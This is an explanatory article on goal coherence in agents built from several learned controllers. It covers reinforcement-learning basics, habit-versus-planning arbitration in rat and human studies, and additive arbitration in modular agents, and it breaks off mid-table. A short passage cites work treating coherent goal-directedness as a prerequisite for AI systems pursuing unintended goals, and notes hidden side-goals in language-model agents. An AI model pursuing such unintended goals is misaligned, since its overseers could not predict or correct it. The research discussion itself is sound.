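# Goal coherence in agents built from many parallel learned controllers

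## What does it mean for one agent to contain several controllers?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that affect them, such as a program that plays a video game or a robot that collects cans. Several parts of an agent may help choose its actions, even though people usually speak of the agent as having one goal. A *controller* is a learned part of an agent that can propose or rank actions by itself, and *arbitration* is the process that settles which action the agent takes when controllers disagree. Neuroscientists have evidence that brains run at least two controllers in parallel. Engineers have built artificial agents with several controllers, and a neural network trained as a single block might also develop several without anyone designing them. *Goal coherence* is the degree to which one stable ranking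 of outcomes explains all of an agent's choices, and it can be high or low in an agent with many controllers.

### Reward, policy and value in a corridor

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods for training agents by trial and error. Its basic definitions appear in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). At each step the agent observes its situation and acts, and the environment returns a *reward*, which is a single number. (Engineers in control theory use "controller" for the whole agent. Here it means only a part.)

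As an example, suppose an agent moves along a corridor of 21 squares, numbered 0 to 20 from left to right. Food lies on square 0 and water on square 20. The agent starts on square 10 and can step left or right. For now, it gets a reward of 1 when it stands on the food square and no reward anywhere else.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, such as "step left nine times out of ten, wherever you are". A *value estimate* is a prediction of the total future reward that follows from a situation or an action. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies the reward by a *discount factor* between 0 and 1. If reaching the food gives a reward of 1 and the factor is 0.9, the value is 0.9 at one step from the food and 0.9 to the tenth power, about 0.35, at ten steps. Discounting keeps the total finite when a task never ends,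 and it favours the quicker route. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with a factor of 0.99, in which a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at 15 steps' distance and 0.84 at 17.

The agent has to learn these values. One common method moves the stored value of a square toward the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next square. Suppose the agent already values square 0 at 1 and square 1 at 0, and each update covers half the distance. After one step from square 1 to square 0, the stored value of square 1 rises to 0.45. After a second, it rises to 0.675, and with more steps it approaches 0.9. Over many walks, the value spreads back along the corridor.

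Some training methods use two learned parts, an *actor*, which is the policy, and a *critic*, which estimates value to train the actor. Suppose the critic estimates the value of square 10 at 0.35, and the actor steps right to square 11. Square 11 is worth 0.31, which one step of discounting reduces to 0.28. Because 0.28 is lower than the critic's estimate of 0.35, training makes the actor a little less likely to step right from square 10.

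Agents can also differ in how they use experience to choose actions. *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, by Drummond and Niv, describes two ways. *Model-free control* chooses by stored values learned from past reward, without working out consequences. *Model-based control* uses a learned model of the world to work out what each action would lead to. If someone moves the food to square 20 in full view of the agent, a model-based agent can turn right at once. A model-free agent keeps stepping left until enough unrewarded walks have lowered the old values, because each stored value is a single number that doesn't record how much each outcome contributed. However, model-free control takes less time and computation than planning because it only looks up the highest value, and it doesn't depend on an accurate model.

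An agent's training method does not determine which kind of control it uses. *General agents contain world models* (2025) cites growing evidence that agents trained by model-free methods may still learn implicit world models.

### Three kinds of multiplicity

"Several controllers" can mean several estimates of the value of one goal, several policies that serve one goal, or several goals. People confuse them because all three can produce conflicting actions.

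Agents commonly hold several estimates of one goal. DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games, estimates the value of every available action and takes the one with the highest value. It also keeps an older copy of its value network beside the current one. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) compared the two copies when they were a single training update apart. In a typical run, the highest-valued action differed in about 10% of states. The researchers had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change of that size would take, and the median answer was 1,000. Late in training, when performance was flat, the highest-valued action still changed in about 5% of states at every update.

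The corridor shows how this can happen with only one reward. On square 1, next to the food, stepping left is worth 0.90 and stepping right 0.73. On square 10, the values are 0.35 and 0.28. An error of 0.05 in each estimate can reverse this order on square 10 but not on square 1. Two estimates of the same food reward may therefore favour opposite directions in the middle of the corridor. Schaul and colleagues found less churn under a method that widens the gaps between action values, which fits this account. However, they think the main cause is the large, noisy updates of deep networks.

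Several policies can likewise serve one goal. If the corridor agent has both a habit, built from stored values, and a planner, and we then move the food to square 20, the habit selects left and the planner selects right. Both are for reaching the same food, but the habit is out of date. Drummond and Niv make this point about the brain's two systems, which sometimes disagree because they compute the same quantity by different algorithms. Controllers can also divide the labour. Sutton and Barto's chapter mentions robots in which one agent makes high-level decisions and a lower-level agent carries them out. These two agents choose different things and need not compete.

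An agent has several goals when water also brings reward and a separate learner handles each need. On square 10, the food learner ranks left first and the water learner ranks right first, and each ranking is correct for that learner's reward. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, built an agent of this type, with one learner for each bodily variable it had to keep in balance. Each learner had its own reward and suggested actions to a decision process.

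With perfect information and unlimited practice, the two estimates of the food's value would converge, and so would the habit and the planner. The food learner and the water learner would still rank opposite actions first, because they differ on which outcome is better. Only this kind of disagreement threatens goal coherence directly. The other two kinds cause errors and delays in reaching an agreed outcome.

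Having several goals can make an agent incoherent, but it doesn't have to. An agent with a single reward of 1 for food and 0.8 for water cares about two things and ranks them consistently. With separate learners, much depends on the arbitration, which decides which learner has control. Suppose the food learner goes first and control changes hands every 20 steps. The agent walks to the food, waits, crosses to the water and then crosses back, so it appears to follow a single plan for staying alive. If the same learners switch every eight steps instead, the agent walks back and forth between square 10 and square 2 forever, always turning back two steps before the food. No ranking that puts food or water above going without both explains that behaviour.

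### A working test for separate controllers

Under a reasonable working test, two parts of an agent count as separate controllers if their outputs differ on some inputs, if an experimenter can disable one without disabling the other, and if something selects between them when their outputs conflict. The brain's two systems roughly meet this test. They can favour different actions, damage to either circuit leaves the other in control, and Drummond and Niv describe a theory in which control goes to the system whose estimate is more certain.

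An ordinary actor and critic do not count as two controllers. The critic in the corridor example assigns values to squares but does not rank actions, and deleting it after training would not change the agent's behaviour. Some methods train a critic that scores each action, and such a critic can disagree with its actor. But after training the actor alone chooses what to do, so the disagreement does not need to be resolved.

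The test is easy to apply when an engineer has built and labelled the parts, but every condition is hard to check in a network trained as a whole.

An observer who sees only an agent's actions cannot tell from their frequencies alone whether it contains controllers that disagree. If the corridor agent steps left 45% of the time and right 55%, two controllers may be taking turns, or a single controller may value the two actions almost equally. Murphy gives an example of the second case, in which a standard rule for randomised choice picks between two actions valued at 4.9 and 5.1 with probabilities 0.45 and 0.55.

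Disabling one part requires knowing where it is. Neuroscientists look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one function and spares another, while damage to a second region does the reverse. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) ran this test on small networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. They scored how cleanly each of two tasks with no computation in common could fail alone, with 0 meaning no separation. In one type of network, removing the neurons most associated with each task gave a score of 0.59. In another type, the same procedure gave 0.00 because the functions, though separable, lay across the same neurons. When the researchers first learned a rotation of this network's internal coordinates and then removed directions in the new space, the score rose to 0.37, and a more flexible transformation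 raised it to 0.47.

Given that result, failing to find specialised neurons is only weak evidence that an agent has no hidden controllers. But Saha and colleagues knew which two tasks they were looking for and learned the transformation from labelled examples of each. Nobody has such labels for a controller that isn't yet known to exist.

Networks can also compensate for damage. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed one attention layer of a language model (a layer that moves information between words), another attention layer increased its effect. So if removing a controller doesn't change behaviour, the controller may have been idle, or a backup may have compensated for its loss. But apparent compensation may not be evidence of a backup controller. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats each deletion as a dose whose size depends on whether the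 experimenter sets a component to zero or to its average value, and some doses push the network outside its normal range of activity. The paper also cites earlier work by Rushing and Nanda that traced part of the self-repair to a routine rescaling step rather than a second controller.

An unlabelled network may not have a separate arbitrator. Two sets of internal signals might each add to the scores for "left" and "right", with the higher total determining the action. Addition then settles the disagreement, but addition happens throughout a network, so the arbitration test gives a clear result only when the first two conditions already hold.

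### Goal coherence as a matter of degree

Here, a *goal* is an outcome that an agent's behaviour reliably brings about across changed circumstances. Reliability comes in degrees, and so does coherence. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify this idea. They choose a candidate goal and work out how an agent pursuing it would behave at every level of competence, assuming as little else as possible. Then they take the level that best predicts the agent's actual behaviour and measure how much better it predicts than chance.

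Their example is a mouse with cheese placed at random on its left or right. The corridor agent is in a similar situation if someone shuffles the positions of the food and water before each trial. An agent that always heads for the food scores 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the maximum for a two-way choice. One that heads for the food 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that chooses between the two with equal probability scores 0.

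An agent that goes to the food on even days and to the water on odd days scores 0 when measured against either goal, although its behavior on any given day is fully goal-directed. It would get a full score if it were credited with the single goal of "food on even days, water on odd days". *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises the problem of how to distinguish one goal from another specified in finer detail, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. This is a good objection to any claim of an absolute score. It is a weaker objection to comparisons in which the investigator fixes the list of outcomes beforehand and then tests the ranking on choices that weren't used to find it.

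Studies of coherence in language models mostly use choices between pairs of outcomes. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) measures coherence by the probability of a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Cycles were rarer in more capable models. But some cycles came from models that favour whichever option is listed in a particular position, so a low coherence score does not prove that a model has rival goals.

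*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a single ranking to each of seven models' choices, and these rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. But the paper also reports a gap between the rankings and what the models do. The choices that a single ranking fails to predict may have a pattern too. If a model picks food over water 70% of the time and water over salt 80% of the time, then any single ranking with independent random noise implies that it picks food over salt at least 80% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found violations of this rule in every model and dataset it tested, too many for one ranking with such noise to explain. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses a demanding standard. It holds that the true test of coherence is whether preferences generalise to new cases, and it finds current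 models less coherent than earlier work had suggested.

### Coherence and prediction

Coherence matters in practice because nobody can test an AI agent in every situation it will meet. An observer who knows the agent's goal can use it to predict behaviour in untested situations. For example, an agent that reliably seeks food will probably follow the food when it moves. Coherence also matters for safety. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) regard coherent, goal-directed behaviour as a prerequisite for an AI system's pursuit of unintended goals.

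Even a perfectly coherent agent is only partly predictable. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) proved limits on what an observer can infer about an agent, even when the observer knows its goal and past behaviour. In their example, a medical AI chooses treatments, and two different models of the disease fit everything the observer has seen. If the patients start a second drug that fixes their blood pressure, the AI would recommend treatment if it had learned one model and recommend against it if it had learned the other. The observer cannot tell which model the AI has learned.

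When an agent has several goals, we also don't know which controller will prevail, and good performance can hide this uncertainty. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate a grid to a goal square. When the grid also held a key that opened nothing, the agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wasted moves went toward the key. The success rate alone would not reveal this behaviour, which might come from a second goal or from a mistaken belief that keys are useful.

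The corridor agent with 20-step turns has the same weakness in a simpler form. In a corridor of 21 squares, it eats and drinks on schedule, and an observer who watched it for a year could conclude that its only goal was to stay fed and watered. But if the corridor has 61 squares and the agent starts in the middle, on square 30, it keeps walking 20 steps toward the food and 20 steps back, and never reaches either end.

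## How does the brain choose between its control systems?

Psychologists distinguish habits from plans with *outcome devaluation*, a test in which they make a reward worthless after training and check whether the animal still works for it. If the corridor agent finds out that the food on square 0 has gone bad, its planner no longer sends it there, but its habit still does.

### What rats do when their food loses its value

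In a typical experiment, a hungry rat learns to press a lever, which drops a food pellet into a tray called the magazine, and then to enter the magazine and eat. The experimenter next devalues the pellets by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by pairing them with illness. The rat then gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers anything. If pellets still arrived, the rat could learn from them that pressing was no longer worthwhile, and the test would mix old knowledge with new learning.

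*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) brought together the results of many such experiments. After moderate training, rats press less for devalued pellets than for pellets they still want, but after extensive training they press about as much for either. Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it becomes less frequent after devaluation and habitual if it persists.

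However, practice alone does not produce a habit. If a rat can press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, both actions stay sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. Entering the magazine, the last action before eating, also stays sensitive, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the experiment that Daw and colleagues reproduce, the effect was statistically significant only when the researchers pooled the healthy rats with two groups that had brain damage.

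Damage to different parts of the brain removes one pattern or the other. The dorsolateral striatum is part of a structure deep in the forebrain that receives dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning. Rats with damage there, or without its dopamine supply, learn the task fairly normally but never form the habit, so their pressing stays sensitive to devaluation however long they train. Damage to any of several other areas makes even moderately trained pressing insensitive to devaluation. These areas include the prelimbic cortex (part of the rat's prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain), the dorsomedial striatum and the basolateral amygdala. In monkeys, damage to the orbitofrontal cortex has the same effect.

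This is a double dissociation, and it is the main reason for thinking that the brain has two controllers rather than one that changes with practice. Researchers also found that inactivating the infralimbic cortex, another prefrontal area, in overtrained rats made their pressing sensitive to devaluation again. This supports the same conclusion, because the planner must have survived the long training even though it no longer determined what the rats did.

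### Control by the more certain system

Daw and colleagues explain these findings with a model in which two controllers learn in parallel from the same experience. Both estimate the probability that an action will eventually lead to a valued reward if the rat chooses well afterwards, but they use different methods.

The stored-value controller is model-free. It learns the value of pressing the lever from the value of the situation that follows, as in the corridor, and keeps no record of which food produced that value.

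The planner learns a tree of the outcomes that actions lead to. In the lever task, pressing the lever delivers a pellet to the magazine, and entering the magazine then leads to food, while entering the magazine first leads to nothing. To value the lever press, the planner searches forward through the tree to the food and uses the food's current value.

Each controller also tracks how uncertain its estimate is. It represents the estimate as a range of possible values with a mean and a *variance*, the average squared distance of those values from the mean. This uncertainty differs from risk. If a lever gives a reward on half of all presses and a controller has learned that rate exactly, the outcome of each press is still unpredictable, but the variance of the estimate is zero.

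For each action, the model takes the mean from whichever controller has the lower variance and ignores the other, even if the other's mean is higher. It then picks an action using a standard randomised rule that favours higher values.

The balance shifts with training because the two controllers have different sources of uncertainty. Both start out uncertain, but the planner learns more from each experience. Suppose a rat already knows that pressing delivers a pellet and now discovers that entering the magazine leads to food. The planner can immediately combine these facts and raise the value of pressing. The stored-value controller raises only the value of entering the magazine, and the value of pressing doesn't start to rise until the rat presses again. Neither controller ever becomes completely certain, because the model assumes that the world may change and that old evidence gradually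 loses relevance.

The planner has a second source of uncertainty, which practice does not remove. Searching a large tree takes so much computation that the brain has to use shortcuts, such as leaving some branches unexplored. Daw and colleagues represent the resulting errors as noise that builds up with every step of search. Valuing a lever press takes one more step than valuing a magazine entry, so its estimated value is noisier.

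The following numbers are invented but of the same order as the variances in the simulations, which ranged from 0 to about 0.04. Suppose each step of search adds 0.004 to the planner's variance, for a total of 0.004 for a magazine entry and 0.008 for a lever press.

| Action and training | Planner's variance (ignorance + search noise) | Stored-value controller's variance | In control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
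| Lever press, 10 rewarded trials | 0.006 + 0.008 = 0.014 | 0.030 | Planner |
| Lever press, 100 rewarded trials | 0.001 + 0.008 = 0.009 | 0.007 | Stored value |
| Magazine entry, 100 rewarded trials | 0.001 + 0.004 = 0.005 | 0.006 | Planner |
| Lever press, 100 rewarded trials shared between two actions and two foods | 0.002 + 0.008 = 0.010 | 0.014 | Planner |

For example, after 10 trials the planner estimates the value of pressing the lever at 0.8, while the stored value is 0.5. The model uses the planner's estimate because it has the lower variance. Entering the empty magazine is worth 0, so if the probability of each action is proportional to *e* raised to five times its value, the rat presses the lever 98% of the time. If the experimenter then devalues the pellets, the planner's search ends at a food worth nothing, the value of pressing falls to 0, and the rat is equally likely to press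 the lever or enter the magazine.

After 100 trials, the stored value has also risen to 0.8 and its variance has fallen below the planner's. Devaluation changes the planner's estimate to 0 as before, but the model no longer uses that estimate. The stored value remains 0.8, so the rat still presses 98% of the time. In the two-food case, each action gets only part of the rat's experience. This affects the stored-value controller more because it uses experience less efficiently, so the planner stays in control and pressing stays sensitive to devaluation.

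One rule reproduces the effect of overtraining and both exceptions to it. But the shift to habit depends on the search noise, which Daw and colleagues assumed rather than measured. Without that noise, the planner would stay ahead, because it makes better use of the same data at every stage. They also aimed to reproduce the overall pattern, not exact rates of pressing.

The model makes a prediction that distinguishes it from an older theory. Some actions become sensitive to devaluation only if the rat has already tasted the food in its devalued state, for instance when full. The usual explanation is that the planner has to learn the food's new value. Daw and colleagues suggest instead that tasting the food makes the planner's estimate more certain, which helps the planner take control from the stored-value system. If they are right, rats whose stored-value system is damaged should not need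 to taste the food first, because their planner already has control.

### Estimating reliability from past errors

Keeping a full range of possible values for every action takes a lot of computation, and an arbitrator that needs more computation than it saves would be pointless. Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014), in *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning*, tested in people a scheme that needs less computation. The scheme gives each system a *reliability*, a running score of how well the system has predicted recently.

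The scores come from two kinds of prediction error. A *reward prediction error* is the difference between the reward a person gets and the reward the stored values predicted. A *state prediction error* measures how unexpected a new situation is under the planner's model of the world. *Core Reinforcement Learning Computations Underlying Distinct Behavioral Strategies* (Ding, 2025) gives the calculations.

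For the model-free system, the brain would keep a running average of the size of its reward prediction errors, ignoring their sign. Reliability is the largest error so far minus this average, divided by the largest error. If the largest error is 1 and the average is 0.4, reliability is 0.6. If the next error is 0.9 and each update moves the average a fifth of the way toward the new error, the average rises to 0.5 and reliability falls to 0.5.

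For the model-based system, the scheme counts how many recent moves between situations went as expected, within some tolerance. Ding's formula divides the mean of an estimated probability by its variance, but with only two categories, expected and unexpected, the variances cancel. Reliability is the number of expected moves plus one, divided by the total plus two, so it is 9/12, or 0.75, when eight of ten moves went as expected and 0.5 when five did.

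These scores set two rates, one for shifting weight towards the planner and one for shifting it back. The more reliable a system is, the more slowly weight shifts away from it. In a stable environment, the planner's weight settles at the first rate divided by the sum of both. For example, if weight moves to the planner at a rate of 0.3 and back at 0.1, the planner's weight settles at 0.75. If the planner then gives an action a value of 0.2 and the action's stored value is 0.8, the blended value is 0.35. In the 2005 model, which gives control to a single system, the action's value would be either 0.2 or 0.8.

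Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty had people make two choices in a row to collect tokens. In some periods every type of token paid. In others only one type paid, and that type could change, which made the stored values unreliable. The researchers also varied how often a choice led to its usual next situation, either 90% or 50% of the time. As the scheme predicts, people planned more when only one type of token paid and when their choices had predictable results. Brain imaging showed that activity in two regions tracked the reliability of the two systems and the comparison between them. These regions were the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex, on the lower side of the front of the brain, and the frontopolar cortex, at its very front.

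*Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the difficulty of planning also affects which system people use. Its 24 participants also made two choices to win tokens, but the cash value of each token changed from trial to trial, and the second choice offered either two or four options. People planned more when there were four options, although the researchers had expected the extra options to overload the planner and push people towards stored values. People fell back on stored values when there were four options and the results of their choices were also unpredictable.

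Kim and colleagues compared 117 versions of the arbitration model, and the best one included this interaction. A separate measure, which scored each choice against that of an ideal planner, showed a similar effect. Even so, the effect of the number of options is hard to interpret. The researchers point out that with four options, a person tries each one less often, so the stored values also become less accurate.

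They scanned 22 of the participants with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. Activity in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex again rose with the reliability of each system, and it most closely followed the higher of the two. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked the blended value of the chosen action. This is roughly what one would expect if the first region sets the weights and the second holds the result. However, a signal for the higher reliability doesn't identify the more reliable system, and Kim and colleagues say nobody knows how neurons use any of these signals to shift control.

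Interfering with the brain gives more direct evidence than imaging, but so far that evidence is more about the planner than the arbitrator. In *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) found that disrupting the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex made people rely more on model-free control. Disrupting the left side impaired planning only in people with a low working memory capacity. Kim and colleagues found state prediction errors in the dorsolateral area, which lies above the region that Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty identified. The disruption may therefore have damaged the planner itself, and any well-functioning arbitrator would then shift control away from it.

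### The cost of planning

All these models keep the planner running even when habit is in control, so that the two systems can be compared. This is a practical weakness, because relying on habit then saves no effort. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this about their own model and suspect that in everyday life the planner eventually switches off.

Ding describes an alternative by Keramati and colleagues (2011) that avoids the problem by having the agent decide whether to plan before it does any planning. The agent compares the expected benefit of knowing the true values with the reward it would lose while deliberating. Suppose the stored values are 0.6 for left and 0.5 for right, and there is a 10% chance that planning would show right to be worth 0.8. Planning would then gain 0.2 one time in ten, an average of 0.02. If planning takes two seconds, and acting on habit earns 0.05 per second, the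 agent would lose 0.10 by planning, so it should act on habit.

The calculation needs only the stored values and their uncertainty. The theory also fits an old observation that rats in mazes at first stop at junctions and look both ways, but do so less with more training. Its main weakness is the assumption that planning, given enough time, yields almost perfect values. The 2005 model assumes nearly the opposite, because it explains habits as a result of errors in the search.

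### More than two systems

*Why and how the brain weights contributions from a mixture of experts* (2021) extends reliability-based arbitration beyond habits and plans. The review describes the brain as a "mixture of experts", systems that each propose a strategy and gain control according to how reliable their predictions have been. On this view, the brain also favors simpler experts over more demanding ones. The review suggests that one mechanism may govern many experts at once, including those that learn from other people.

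Some imaging evidence supports a shared mechanism. *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* studied how people weigh social information against their own learning. Part of the activity related to this choice was in the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex and overlapped with the region that Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty had found. Overlap in a brain scan is weak evidence that the same neurons do both jobs, because each point in a scan averages over many cells.

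Not everyone arbitrates between strategies. In *Heterogeneity in strategy use during arbitration between experiential and observational learning*, Charpentier, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran an online task with groups of 126 and 493 people. Participants chose between two tokens, and could learn which one gave rewards from their own results or by watching another player who already knew. On average, when people's own recent results were inconsistent, they relied less on those results and more on the other player. But when the researchers fitted models to each person separately, this flexible arbitration described a substantial part of the sample but not all of it. Other people kept a fixed mixture of the two strategies, used only one, or followed a rule unrelated to the task, such as always preferring one side.

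This matters for the earlier experiments, which usually looked for one model that best described everybody. A group of 24 people may appear to arbitrate on average even if several of them don't arbitrate.

*Active reinforcement learning versus action bias and hysteresis* argues that the mixture of competing systems should also include "nonexpert" controllers, which contribute biases such as a preference for a particular action. Another such bias would be a tendency to repeat the last action, and a recent experiment on mice found a brain signal that seems to teach this tendency.

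### A controller that repeats actions without valuing them

In the models above, a habit is a stored value. Other theorists have proposed that a habit is just a link between a situation and the action that usually follows it, with no stored value. Such a system would learn from an *action prediction error*, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the system predicted that action. If the system predicts a left turn with 50% probability after a sound and the animal turns left, the error is 0.5. After many left turns, the prediction might rise to 95%, and the error for another left turn would be only 0.05. These errors are the same whether or not the turns earned a reward.

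Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, looked for this signal in thirsty mice. The mice heard a burst of tones and had to go to one port for water if the tones were mostly low and to the other if mostly high. The researchers measured dopamine at the rear of the striatum, called the tail, and at its base, called the ventral striatum.

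Dopamine in the ventral striatum behaved like a reward prediction error. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site, and the rise shrank as the mouse learned the task. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the same movement produced a larger rise, as expected if the noise made the movement less predictable. Unexpectedly large or small rewards did not significantly change dopamine in the tail.

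Greenstreet and colleagues then used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail of the striatum at the moment of choice. Over a session, the mice became more likely to make the choice paired with the light. Triggering the release when the outcome arrived had no such effect, and the mice did not prefer places where they received the stimulation. The dopamine therefore seems to have strengthened the link between sound and action without acting as a reward.

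A system that only repeats past actions can't discover which actions earn reward. One computer model combined an actor and critic, which learned from reward, with a value-free controller, which learned from action prediction errors. The value-free controller alone never learned the task, because it began with random choices and kept repeating them. The actor and critic could learn the task without the value-free controller, but the combination learned faster. Once the actor began to favour the correct side, the value-free controller learned that preference and strengthened it.

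In the model, control also moved from the actor to the value-free controller without an arbitrator. Greenstreet and colleagues assumed that the actor's learned connections decay when reward prediction errors are small, which happens once the task is familiar. By then the value-free controller had copied the correct choices, so it took over as the actor weakened. Experiments in mice fit this account. Switching off neurons in the tail had no significant effect early in training, but it consistently disrupted choices once a mouse was choosing correctly more than 65% of the time.

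This is good evidence for a value-free teaching signal, but somewhat weaker evidence that the signal produces habits in the psychologists' sense. A controller that stores no outcomes should be insensitive to devaluation, but Greenstreet and colleagues took this prediction from earlier models and did not confirm it with a devaluation test. They also saw responses to threats in the same part of the striatum, so action prediction errors are not the only signal there.

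On the 2005 account, a habitual rat presses a lever because its stored value for pressing is still high. If the value-free account is right, the rat presses because it has always pressed in that box. Both accounts explain why the rat keeps pressing after the reward is devalued, so the standard devaluation test cannot distinguish between them.

### Are there really two systems?

The strongest objection to this scheme is that the two systems may be too mixed for arbitration between them to make much sense. Much of the evidence comes from the two-step task, in which a person first chooses between two options. Each option usually leads to its own second stage but occasionally leads to the other's, and a choice at the second stage may win money. If an option leads to the unusual second stage and the person wins, a model-free learner repeats that option because it ended in a win, while a planner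 switches to the other option because it is more likely to lead back to the stage where the person won.

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, found that people's choices showed both model-based and model-free influences. The prediction error signal in the ventral striatum, which they had expected to be purely model-free, reflected both kinds of prediction in the same proportions that best explained the choices. They concluded that this challenges the idea of a separate model-free learner.

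The models also blend the two systems. In the standard model of the two-step task, as *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (2017) describes it, the planner uses the model-free learner's values for the second stage, since there are no later moves to plan. Daw, Niv and Dayan had already noted that a planner can search part of the way and use stored values for the rest. A chess program does the same when it looks several moves ahead and then scores the resulting position.

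Supporters of two systems reply that damage to the dorsolateral striatum removes habits and leaves planning, while damage to the prelimbic cortex does the opposite. If one blended system controlled behaviour, damage should make an animal worse at everything or shift it in one direction only. For this reason, Daw, Niv and Dayan rejected theories that combine the two systems into one. They acknowledged that strict separation was a simplification, since the circuits are connected and may help to train each other.

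Brain imaging also supports a distinct model-free system. Ding tested many people on the two-step task and found both model-free and model-based learning signals in the striatum. Model-free computation appeared widespread among people who used different strategies. Kim and colleagues found value signals for the two systems in partly different places, with planned values in several prefrontal areas and stored values in the posterior putamen (a part of the striatum) and an area involved in movement. These findings depend on the models fitted to people's choices, so they are weaker evidence than the lesion studies.

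The objection and the reply are compatible. A mixed signal in the ventral striatum shows that information from the planner reaches a region once thought to be purely model-free, but the damage that abolishes habits is in the dorsolateral striatum. The rat's brain appears to have two controllers that can work alone but normally share information. The rat evidence is strong on the first two conditions of the working test for separate controllers, that the parts can disagree and that an experimenter can disable either one. It is much less clear that anything selects between them. Control might pass to the more certain system, a weighted sum might blend their values, or one system might fade as the other strengthens.

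### Two systems with one reward

In Daw, Niv and Dayan's model, "both controllers are pursuing identical rational ends", and the stored-value controller is sometimes the better way to reach them. They reject the view of some economists that impulsive behaviour comes from an emotional system interfering with a rational one. An overtrained rat that presses a lever for spoiled pellets does so because its stored value is out of date, not because it has a second goal. The same is true of the corridor agent whose habit still heads for the food's old position.

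The same holds for an AI agent that combines stored values with planning, even if it keeps working for something that has lost its value. A value-free controller would be even less of a rival because it does not seek any outcome. It may repeat an action long after the reason for it has gone, but it would not find a new route if someone blocked the old one.

The arbitration methods proposed for the brain also depend on this common purpose. Comparing variances or recent errors makes sense when two systems predict the same reward, because the more accurate prediction is then the better guide. Such a comparison cannot choose between the corridor's food learner and water learner, because both could have zero variance and no prediction errors.

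## What happens when an agent is built from separate learners?

Comparing accuracy can't settle a conflict between the corridor's food learner and water learner, so an agent built from such learners needs another rule for choosing actions. Most commonly, every learner scores every action, and the agent adds up the scores and takes the action with the highest total.

A *modular agent* is one that an engineer has deliberately built from separate learners, each with its own reward. Because the engineer chose the learners and their rewards, we can work out exactly when disagreement between the learners harms the agent as a whole.

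### Adding up the learners' values

Russell and Zimdars, in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, described a central arbitrator that receives a value for each possible action from every learner and picks the action with the largest sum. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a general version of this design. Let *Q*ⱼ(*x*, *a*) be learner *j*'s estimate of the discounted reward it will get if the agent takes action *a* in situation *x*. The arbitrator computes

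*Q*(*x*, *a*) = *w*₁*Q*₁(*x*, *a*) + *w*₂*Q*₂(*x*, *a*) + … + *w*ₙ*Q*ₙ(*x*, *a*)

and takes the action with the highest total. The weights *w*ⱼ set how much each learner's reward counts.

Suppose the corridor agent uses this rule with equal weights and can collect the food and the water once each. On square 10, the food learner assigns 0.35 to a step left and 0.28 to a step right, and the water learner assigns the reverse. Both totals are 0.63, so the agent picks a direction at random. If it goes left, the totals on square 9 are 0.64 for left and 0.63 for right, and the gap widens with every step. After the agent eats, the food learner stops contributing to the totals, and the water learner directs the agent to the other end.

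The design is attractive mainly because each learner has a much smaller problem to solve. Laroche and colleagues tested it on a game called Pac-Boy, in which a character collects fruit in a maze of 76 squares while two ghosts move at random. Any of 75 squares may hold a fruit, so the game has about 10²⁸ possible situations. A learner responsible for a single fruit needs only Pac-Boy's position, which gives it 76 situations. A learner for one ghost needs both Pac-Boy's position and the ghost's, which gives it 5,776.

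Separate values can also be easier to learn. In another test, Laroche and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 examples from a small grid with five fruits. Some networks learned the true value of each position, which depends on the best order for collecting all the fruits. Others learned a cruder value, the sum of what each fruit would be worth if it were the only one. The cruder values were easier to learn from so few examples, and learning them separately for each fruit was faster still, although an agent with perfect knowledge does better with the true values. The advantage disappeared when the discount factor was close to 1.

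### Why the total can favour doing nothing

Suppose an agent has three possible actions. It can take goal 1, take goal 2, or stay where it is. Each goal pays a reward of 1 to its own learner and ends the task, and the discount factor is 0.9. The agent should obviously take one of the goals at once, but these are the values it adds up:

| Action | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
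| Take goal 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Take goal 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stay | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

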